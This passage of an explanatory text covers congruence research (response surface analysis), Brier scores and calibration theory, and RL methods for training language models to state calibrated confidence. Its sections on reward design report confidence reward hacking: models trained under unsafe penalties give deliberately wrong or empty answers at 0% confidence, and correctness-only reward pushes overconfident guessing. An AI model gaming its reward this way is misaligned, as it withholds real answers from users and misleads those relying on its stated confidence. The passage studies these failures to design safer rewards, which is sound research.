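Most of these objections don't apply to someone who has settled on a target and whose scales can be compared directly. If confidence should equal accuracy, the target limits the gap between them, so there is no reason not to calculate it. The objection about precision still applies, because the gap is often noisier than either measure alone.

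### Testing whether a match pays

A gap score shows how far people are from a match, on the assumption that a match is worth having. Testing that assumption requires data on an outcome. Edwards's alternative is to keep the two measures separate and fit a polynomial to the outcome. If X is the construct, Y the referent and Z the outcome, the equation is

Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y².

A researcher who predicts Z from the squared difference is using a special case of it:

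Z = b₀ + c(X − Y)² = b₀ + cX² − 2cXY + cY².

Comparing the two equations term by term gives four constraints:

- b₁ = 0
- b₂ = 0
- b₃ = b₅
- b₄ = −2b₃

If a closer match improves the outcome, c is also negative, so b₃ and b₅ are negative and b₄ is positive. (An absolute difference has a sharp corner at X = Y, so testing it takes an equation with separate slopes on either side.) The full equation can be used to test each constraint against the data, and Edwards says in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology* that constraints of this kind usually fail.

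Matching two quantities may bring no benefit. The Change Lab's *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis*, a tutorial on the method, describes a 2018 study in which Humberg and colleagues tested whether people are happiest when their estimate of their own vocabulary matches its actual size. They found no evidence for this. People who rated their vocabulary higher reported greater well-being, whatever their test score. This doesn't make overconfidence a good target for translators, because their clients care about something other than the translator's well-being.

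### Reading the surface

The polynomial describes a surface whose height at each pair of X and Y values is Z. Researchers usually subtract the midpoint of the scale from X and Y first, so that zero means the middle of the scale on both.

Two lines across the floor are especially informative. Along X = Y the two quantities always match, and only their shared level changes. Substituting X for Y gives

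Z = b₀ + (b₁ + b₂)X + (b₃ + b₄ + b₅)X².

Under the four constraints both brackets are zero, so the surface is flat and all matches are equally good. Along X = −Y, the mismatch grows in both directions from the centre. Substituting −X for Y gives

Z = b₀ + (b₁ − b₂)X + (b₃ − b₄ + b₅)X².

Under the constraints, this becomes b₀ + 4cX². If c is negative, the surface peaks at a perfect match and falls equally on both sides.

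Edwards applies the method to 358 job seekers, who rated the variety in jobs they had recently interviewed for, the variety they wanted, and how satisfied they would be. If X is actual variety and Y is desired variety, the fitted equation is

Z = 5.628 + 0.314X − 0.118Y − 0.145X² + 0.299XY − 0.102Y².

The curved terms are close to those of a squared difference, which requires b₄ to equal −2b₃. Here b₄ is 0.299 and −2b₃ is 0.290. The main departure is b₁, which should be zero. The table gives the equation's predicted satisfaction for four combinations.

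| Actual variety | Desired variety | Gap | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.88 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 5.48 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 5.51 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 4.65 |

A squared difference would give both matches the same satisfaction and both mismatches the same lower one. In fact, the job with too much variety does slightly better than the match at the low level, and far better than the job with too little. Edwards suggests that varied jobs also bring challenge and autonomy, which people like for their own sake. Along X = −Y the surface peaks at X = 0.432/(2 × 0.546), or about 0.4, where actual variety exceeds desired variety by about 0.8. (Edwards puts the excess at about 0.5, but his coefficients give 0.8.)

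Researchers also look for the ridge, the line along which the surface falls most slowly from its highest point. They write it as Y = p₁₀ + p₁₁X, where

p₁₁ = [b₅ − b₃ + √((b₃ − b₅)² + b₄²)]/b₄.

If b₃ equals b₅ and b₄ is positive, the ridge has a slope of 1, parallel to the line X = Y. If p₁₀ is also zero, the ridge lies on that line.

### How many studies found a true match

In *Toward a Holistic Perspective of Congruence Research With the Polynomial Regression Model*, Yao and Ma (2023) found an exact match in only three of 31 published studies. To count as an exact match, a study had to meet five conditions.

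| Condition | What it means if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| The surface curves downwards along X = −Y | Matching doesn't pay |
| The ridge has an intercept of 0 | The best results come with a slight mismatch in one direction |
| The ridge has a slope of 1 | The ridge crosses X = Y at one level only |
| The surface has no slope along X = Y | High matches and low matches give different results |
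| The surface has no curvature along X = Y | Middling matches and extreme ones give different results |

Matta and Frank object most strongly to the last two conditions. By their count, 25 of the 31 studies examined qualities that are good or bad in themselves, such as trust, and 18 explicitly predicted a level effect, meaning a difference between high matches and low ones. They conclude that 26 of the 31 studies found some form of match. They add that exact matches without level effects are extremely rare in organisational research. In a 2009 study by Edwards and Daniel Cable, only two of 36 direct-effect models showed such a match.

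Matta and Frank concede part of the criticism. Most of the studies in one group of 19 did not report where the ridge lay, so readers couldn't tell an exact match from a shifted one. The reanalysis clarified the results of nine of these studies, and in six of those nine the ridge was shifted for at least one outcome. Matta co-wrote six of the 31 studies, so he is not a neutral judge, but he and Frank list their verdict on every study so that readers can check it.

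Three studies found that equality was best, with no other effects, and 26 found that results tended to get worse as the two quantities moved apart. These counts are compatible, but neither shows where to set the construct when the referent is already fixed.

### From the surface to a target

A manager who decides how much variety to put into a job can change X but has to take the employee's wishes, Y, as given. For a fixed Y, the polynomial is a parabola in X. If b₃ is negative, it peaks at

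X = −b₁/(2b₃) − [b₄/(2b₃)]Y.

This is an estimate of the mapping m. Under it, the best X equals Y at every level of Y only if b₁ = 0 and b₄ = −2b₃, which are two of the four constraints. The other two concern b₂ and b₅, which describe effects the referent has regardless of the construct. For example, reliable systems may give better results than unreliable ones no matter how much people trust them. That is a reason to buy reliable systems, but it doesn't change how much people should trust the system they have.

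The usual tests can therefore mislead someone who is setting a target. If Z = −(X − Y)² + Y, the surface fails Yao and Ma's conditions because it slopes upwards along X = Y, even though the best X for any given Y is Y. If Z = −(X − Y)² + X + Y, the surface peaks at a perfect match along X = −Y, so a researcher might report an exact match with a level effect, even though the best X for any given Y is Y + 0.5.

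For the job seekers, the formula gives X = 1.08 + 1.03Y, so the most satisfying job has about one unit more variety than the applicant wants. (This excess is larger than the 0.8 found along X = −Y because desired variety is held fixed here, but falls along that line as actual variety rises.) This assumes that the coefficients describe causal effects. The job seekers did not get their interviews at random, so jobs with more variety may also have been better in other ways.

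The formula can also show that there is no match to aim for. The Change Lab's main example uses 866 reports from one person, who rated after each conversation how dominant they and the other person had been and how happy they felt, all from 0 to 100. Predicted happiness is 75 when one person scores 80 for dominance and the other 70, but 57 when both score 100, so a mismatch can go with more happiness than a match. An absolute difference score still seems to show that matching helps, since happiness was about 0.1 points lower for each point of difference in dominance (p < .001). The surface also passes the four tests for what the tutorial calls a broad match.

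The more serious problem is that b₄ is 0.000, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.002. If b₄ is zero, Y drops out of the formula for the best X. This person was happiest when their own dominance was about 41, however dominant the other person was, so the best X was a fixed level rather than a match. The surface passed the tests because it is an almost round dome with no clear ridge. The interval for the ridge's slope ran from −32 to 37, which includes 1 but is too wide to show that the slope is close to 1.

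*Modeling Congruence in Organizational Research With Latent Moderated Structural Equations* (2019) attributes conflicting results in this field partly to measurement error, small samples and correlation between the two predictors. The correlation makes it hard to test a target that people already meet. If almost everyone's trust matches reliability, researchers have few mismatches to study when testing whether mismatches do harm.

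### Scores for probabilities

For stated probabilities, one measure of the gap is the calibration error, which small samples inflate. Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the score used to rank the three rain forecasters and the one Murphy split into parts.

Squaring is essential here. Suppose someone believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. With absolute differences, saying 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while saying 100% has one of only 0.3, so exaggeration pays. With squared differences, someone who believes p and says q has an expected penalty of

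p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the speaker states the probability they hold.

Group the answers by stated probability. Let group k contain nₖ of the N answers, with stated probability pₖ and share of right answers oₖ, and let s be the share of right answers overall. Murphy's split is then

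Brier score = (1/N)Σnₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N)Σnₖ(oₖ − s)² + s(1 − s).

The terms are, in order, the calibration error, the discrimination term and the uncertainty.

Suppose an assistant answers 50 questions on a topic where it is right 90% of the time and 50 on a topic where it is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table compares three ways the assistant could state its confidence.

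| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on one topic, 50% on the other | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 95% on one topic, 55% on the other | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.1725 |

Like Ada, an assistant that says 70% every time is a base-rate forecaster, meaning it gives every case the overall rate. Saying 95% and 55% gets a better score despite the overconfidence, just as Cleo beat Ada. Even saying 71% and 31% would score better than always saying 70%, although every statement would be 19 points too low. The score would be 0.17 + 0.19², or about 0.206, compared with 0.21 for always saying 70%.

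Because the uncertainty varies between sets of questions, a Brier score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. A natural benchmark is the base-rate forecaster's score. Saying 90% and 50% gives a score 0.04 below the benchmark of 0.21, a 19% reduction. A simpler benchmark is 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* tested forecasts on 499 patients and found that EuroSCORE, a standard risk score for heart surgery, did worse than 0.25. EuroSCORE was at a disadvantage because it was designed to predict deaths, not discharges.

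The benchmark matters even more when people or models judge their own answers. *How to measure metacognition* points out that the outcome is then their own performance, so the uncertainty depends on how good they are at the task. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475, which is far better than 0.17, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

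A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either, a point made in the title of *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. Suppose wrong answers are so harmful to a user that she accepts an answer unchecked only if it is at least 92% likely to be right. If the assistant says 70% every time, or 90% and 50%, she checks everything. If it says 95% and 55%, she accepts the 50 answers marked 95%, though only 90% of them are right. For her, the overconfident assistant is worse than the one that always says 70%, even though its Brier score is better.

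### A calibration curve without arbitrary bins

The choice of bins can greatly change how well calibrated a forecast appears. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots observed frequency against forecast probability for 92 days of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The plots looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven equal bins.

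This method chooses the bins from the data, assuming that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. Suppose an assistant gives equal numbers of answers a confidence of 50%, 60% and 70%, and is right on 60%, 40% and 80% of them. The drop from 60% to 40% contradicts the assumption, so the method merges those two groups into one bin and uses their average, 50%. The resulting curve runs through 50%, 50% and 80%, so it never falls.

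The curve can also be used to split the score into parts. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when each forecast is replaced with its value on the curve. Discrimination is how much better these corrected forecasts score than the base rate. For the assistant that says 95% and 55%, miscalibration is 0.1725 − 0.17 = 0.0025 and discrimination is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, as before. This version of the split works for any proper scoring rule. Its weakness is that it assumes accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, so if an assistant really is less accurate when it is more confident, the method will treat that pattern as noise.

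### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster who always predicts the base rate has to know it, and will become miscalibrated if it changes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing the base rate, whatever the weather does.

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against Nature that the forecaster loses unless they randomise. If Nature makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

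Randomising works because today's weather can't depend on which forecast is picked. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. So far it has rained on five more of the "45%" days than those forecasts implied, and on five fewer of the "55%" days. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 45% and 55% for today.

| | The coin gives 45% | The coin gives 55% | Expected change in total error |
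|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.55 | Error shrinks by 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Error shrinks by 0.45 | Error grows by 0.55 | +0.05 |

The expected change is the same in both rows, so it makes no difference whether Nature chooses rain or sun. With finer levels the change gets smaller, and over enough days the frequencies come as close to the forecasts as the forecaster likes. (If the two errors differ in size, the forecaster uses the level with the larger error less often. A suitable pair of neighbouring levels exists unless some level is already accurate to within five points.) The forecaster uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that the guarantee holds even for predicting an opponent's behaviour.

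*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that in general the error can shrink only in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many days. It also shows that the forecaster doesn't need to randomize under a slightly more lenient test, in which the forecaster may name two nearby probabilities and the judge uses whichever is closer to the outcome. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

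Passing a calibration test is poor evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone, though they still consider calibration a useful property.

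A stricter calibration test would expose the second forecaster by checking odd and even days separately, because it rains on all the odd days. *Predictions as statements and decisions* discusses a requirement of this type, that forecasts be calibrated for each combination of forecast and circumstances. Whoever runs such a test must first think of the relevant circumstances.

Anyone with Cleo's full record could correct her forecasts by relabelling them. Foster and Hart prove that relabelling also works day by day, while the record is still growing, if one replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the "70%" days so far, the next "70%" becomes "40%". In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, whatever the weather, and requires no knowledge of meteorology.

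### Reporting discrimination beside the match

Anyone who reports a match should therefore report discrimination too. For probabilities, they can use the discrimination term of the Brier score. For trust, they can use the slope of trust against reliability, which is 1 if trust rises as fast as reliability and 0 if users trust every system equally. Research on reliance similarly separates the loss due to following advice at the wrong rate from the loss due to failing to tell good advice from bad.

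Low discrimination can be due to the cases rather than the forecaster. If rain is as random as a coin toss, nobody can do better than 0.25 in the long run, and if four systems are equally reliable, there is no difference in reliability for users to detect. It helps to compare discrimination with the best anyone has achieved on the same cases.

Suppose instead that the four systems are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. One group of users trusts each of them at 75%. Another group trusts them at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%.

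| | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Slope of trust against reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who trust every system at 75% | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Users who trust every system 10 points too little | −10 points | 10 points | 1 |

The signed gap makes the first group look perfect, and the absolute gap makes the two groups look equally good, but only the second group could pick the best system. Telling the second group to add 10 points to their trust would correct their error completely, while the first group would have to learn which systems are better.

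## Matching a model's confidence to its accuracy

Developers can use a proper scoring rule to train a language model as well as to evaluate it. They might do so because the usual way of training models to reason tends to make them overconfident.

The usual method is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each question many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whether the model states 55% confidence or 99%, so the reward doesn't move the stated confidence towards p. It also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average and "I don't know" gets nothing.

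In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. With the usual reward, the model got 63% of its test questions right, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy would be 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and it would receive a Brier penalty of 1 on the 37% of questions it got wrong. Almost all of the trained model's stated confidences were between 90 and 100%.

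### Adding the squared gap to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their remedy RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q after its answer. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

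p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is the squared difference between the model's confidence q and the probability p that its answer is right. The expected reward is therefore highest when q equals p, where it is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average at 70% confidence and 0.40 at 100% confidence. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16 on average.

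Without the reward for correctness, the highest possible reward is 0, and a model can always get it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer well and trained it further without the correctness reward. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

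### When a wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt

Not every proper scoring rule is safe to add to correctness. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With 1 added for a right answer, a model that states q = p has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If a model gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is ln 1 = 0. If it gives an answer with a 20% chance of being right and states 20% confidence, its reward averages 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.8 × (−0.22), or about −0.30. The model therefore gets a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The table compares this reward with RLCR's and with a version of RLCR that doubles the squared penalty.

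| Chance of being right | RLCR | Squared penalty doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under the squared penalty, even an honest model has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), the same quantity as the uncertainty term in Murphy's split. As p rises from 0, this penalty at first grows as fast as the expected reward for correctness, then more slowly. RLCR therefore already gives the penalty the most weight it safely can. If a developer increases that weight to try to improve calibration, hard questions are no longer worth attempting. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected penalty rises so steeply near p = 0 that no finite reward for correctness can outweigh it at every p.

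Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this problem confidence reward hacking and derive a general test for it. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if there is a function w(q), never negative, such that

f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q), g′(q) = −q·w(q), and f(0) ≥ g(0).

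The conditions on the slopes ensure that honesty (q = p) maximizes expected reward. As q changes, the expected reward changes at the rate p·f′(q) + (1 − p)g′(q) = w(q)(p − q), which is at least zero when q is below p and at most zero when q is above it. The condition at zero ensures that an honest model's expected reward never falls as its accuracy p rises. That reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at p = 0, so the condition only requires that a right answer given with 0% confidence get at least as much reward as a wrong one. Under RLCR both get 0, which just meets the condition. The right answer gets −1 with the doubled penalty and minus infinity with the logarithmic penalty, so both of those rewards fail it.

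The plain correctness reward also passes, but only because w is zero everywhere, so it does nothing for calibration. Other safe rewards penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, but q = p is still the best confidence to state. A logarithmic penalty is safe if its weight is small enough and the developer rules out confidences very close to 0.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, so some answers were no longer in the text. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

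| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model correctly answered about a sixth fewer easy questions and less than half as many hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

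The damage varied greatly between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On Big-Math, another mathematics set, the doubled penalty did almost no harm. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained a larger model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic penalty, although its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. An unsafe reward can therefore seem harmless on one dataset and eliminate most of a model's accuracy on another.

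A safe reward does not guarantee accuracy either. One of the rewards that passes the test, a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties, lowered accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. The test identifies which behaviour earns the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

### The same reward from users' thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that RLCR's reward also follows from the threshold rule for acting on advice. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance p of being right is above t. Let the model's reward be 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining to answer. The average reward for answering is then 2p − 1, which is more than the reward for declining whenever p is above t.

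Wu and colleagues first used a similar reward and told the model a random threshold t with each question, but the model declined about equally often whatever t was. They then had the model state a confidence q instead, and treated it as answering every user whose threshold was below q and declining to answer the rest. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward is the same as RLCR's. For a right answer it is q + (q − q²) = 2q − q², where q comes from the users with thresholds below q and q − q² comes from the rest. For a wrong answer it is −q + (q − q²) = −q².

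RLCR therefore gives equal weight to users who will accept a guess and users who need near-certainty. A developer who knows that most users are doctors checking doses could give more weight to high thresholds, and the model would still do best by stating q = p.

A model learns much less from a reward built around a single threshold. Damani and colleagues tried giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward only trains the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, and the calibration error was 0.31, not much better than the original 0.37.

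A single threshold can still be useful when the aim is a decision. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when it was unsure, so that a program could look up the missing fact before the model settled on an answer. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the probability p of being right, writing it gives a higher expected reward when 3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below 4/7 (about 57%). The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% over six datasets. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain probably came from better formatting, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

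### Results on familiar subjects

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to give the model practice at being unsure. On 1,000 test questions with all the necessary paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%.

Discrimination improved less. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 69%. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same 62% accuracy that always gave 62% as its confidence would have scored 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Most of the improvement in the score could therefore have come from learning the average accuracy.

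Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model with the usual training to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model just to predict whether the first one's answers were right worked better. On mathematics, this approach had the same calibration error as RLCR (0.10) and better discrimination (78%, compared with 67%), but it requires running two models instead of one.

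Guo and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence after answering factual questions. The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This is RLCR's reward in different notation. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 0.345 to 0.358. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.23 that a model of this accuracy would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, so the model learned to give higher confidence, on average, to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The share of its wrong answers in the study's most overconfident class, meant for confidence above 70%, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

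Accuracy rose slightly, but the confidence reward could still have limited the gain. Guo and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, and training on correctness alone might have raised accuracy further. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 40% to 63%.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with training on correctness alone. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Their method gave a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 39.5% compared with 36.1%, but 100 problems are too few to establish such a small difference. GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025, solved 68% of the problems and had a calibration error of 0.16. But its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones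 only 71% of the time, compared with 90% for the small model.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy for a long response as a whole but not for each claim in it. Wu and colleagues had a model give a confidence for every step of a solution, but could check only the final answer. They first multiplied the steps' confidences together, so ten steps at 80% each gave the solution about 11%. That is a sensible confidence for a wrong solution, even if 80% is far too high for each step. They then used the lowest confidence of any step instead, which encourages the model to give its weakest step a low confidence. The calibration error for single steps was 0.46 before training, 0.31 after training with the multiplied confidences, and 0.26 after training with the lowest one.

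*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. The model gives a list, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. Each right answer adds 1 to the reward, and the penalty is the average squared gap over the list. In a list of three, each answer's gap therefore has a weight of a third, well inside the safe limit. On a set of medical cases, the lists covered more of the correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

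### New subjects

After training on mathematics, a model's confidence may match its accuracy there but not in history. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated RLCR's training on mathematics with three models, then tested them on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning. The table compares these results with the original ones. In each cell, the first figure is for training on correctness alone and the second is for RLCR.

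| Study, model and training subject | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, new subjects | Calibration error, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7%, 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 | 65.5%, 65.6% | 0.29, 0.17 |
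| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 | 47.6%, 46.0% | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 | 47.2%, 51.0% | 0.48, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 | 40.5%, 42.1% | 0.53, 0.28 |

RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on new subjects in every row. But the error was still between 17 and 28 percentage points, so none of these models would meet a tolerance of 10 points on a subject it hadn't trained on. The error of 0.03 in the first experiment also looks exceptional, since the other rows had errors of at least 0.10 even on the familiar subject. RLCR usually lowered accuracy on the familiar subject by about two points or less, but it lowered the Llama model's by seven. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger assistants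 that most people use.

A low calibration error on one new subject can also be a coincidence. All the models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA got about 90% right on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model trained on correctness alone gives almost every answer a confidence of 85 to 100%, so it appeared well calibrated there.

Wu and colleagues claim that calibration is a skill that carries over even to subjects a model knows little about. They tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it got only 6% right. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% before training to 70% after, so some discrimination did carry over. The calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They describe this as comparable to much larger models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 0.45. But an error of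 0.46 at 6% accuracy suggests that the model was still stating about 50% confidence on average, which is far too high.

Lee and Lee propose a variant that also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. If this second number is r, they subtract a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward for right answers and a multiple of r² from the reward for wrong ones. Their method had a lower calibration error than RLCR in every comparison, for example 0.16 versus 0.20 on new subjects with Qwen2.5-7B. It also lost less accuracy on mathematics.

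Some of this improvement may come from a bias towards low numbers. If both multiples are 1, the best r is pq and the best q is p/(1 + p(1 − p)), which is below p unless p is 0 or 1. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the best stated confidence is then 40%. This bias reduces the measured error of an overconfident model, but would increase the error of a model that was already calibrated.

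### Spoken numbers, repeated answers and internal signals

Researchers also disagree about which measure of confidence should match accuracy. RLCR trains the confidence that the model states as a number in its response. Because this number can differ between responses that give the same answer, Yu and colleagues instead train how much the model's answers vary when it repeats a question. The model answers each question eight times. Their method adds more to the usual reward for a right answer if the other answers match it, and more for a wrong answer if they don't.

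The method scores the spread of a model's answers as e^(−H), where H is the entropy after answers with the same meaning are grouped together. Eight answers split evenly between two meanings score 0.5, and eight answers with different meanings score 0.125. After training on HotpotQA, three models had average calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.13 over four datasets, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for RLCR. Their confidence scores were also better than RLCR's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

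The method needs several answers to produce one confidence score. It also left the Llama model with 27% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. The formula is only one way to convert the spread of answers into confidence, and it can understate accuracy. For example, if 90% of a model's answers to a question are the same correct answer and the other 10% are the same wrong answer, the score is about 0.72 rather than 0.9.

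Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, prefer an internal signal. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or symbol and drawing one. They reserve two symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate

confidence = probability of "high" / (probability of "high" + probability of "low").

The internal number isn't drawn at random, so it avoids the extra error that random sampling adds to written numbers. If the right confidence is 70% but a model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is correct, but the variance adds 0.01 to its expected squared error. Training can also adjust the internal number directly, because the training program can calculate how each small change to the model would affect it. With a written number, the program receives only the reward for each attempt.

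Fan and colleagues also found that written confidences cluster on a few values. They measure this with 1/Σs², where s is the share of responses that use each value. A model whose confidence is 80% half the time and 90% the other half scores 2. Models trained with RLCR scored below 10, and their right and wrong answers often had the same confidence. This finding and a chart by Damani and colleagues, in which RLCR's confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1, can both be true because half a dozen values can cover that range and still be too few to separate many answers.

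An internal signal can be better or worse calibrated than a written number. Damani and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict correctness from a model's internal activity. Its calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on new subjects, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for RLCR's written number. Wu and colleagues tested a signal from the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training. Its error was lower than the written number's on BeyondAIME (0.06 compared with 0.18) but higher on SimpleQA (0.67 compared with 0.46). Fan and colleagues report that their own signal was the best calibrated of the methods they compared in mathematics and code.

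The written number and the internal signal may also be more closely related than this dispute implies. Guo and colleagues examined their model's internals and found evidence that it already had a weak signal of its own reliability before training. They think training mainly improved how the last layers turned this signal into the written number.

Any of the three kinds of confidence can be the construct, with accuracy as the referent. The sensible choice is the kind that a person or program will act on. A program that sends doubtful answers to a human checker can use an internal signal. A reader doesn't see that signal, so calibrating it doesn't help them unless the text conveys it.

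### What the listener believes

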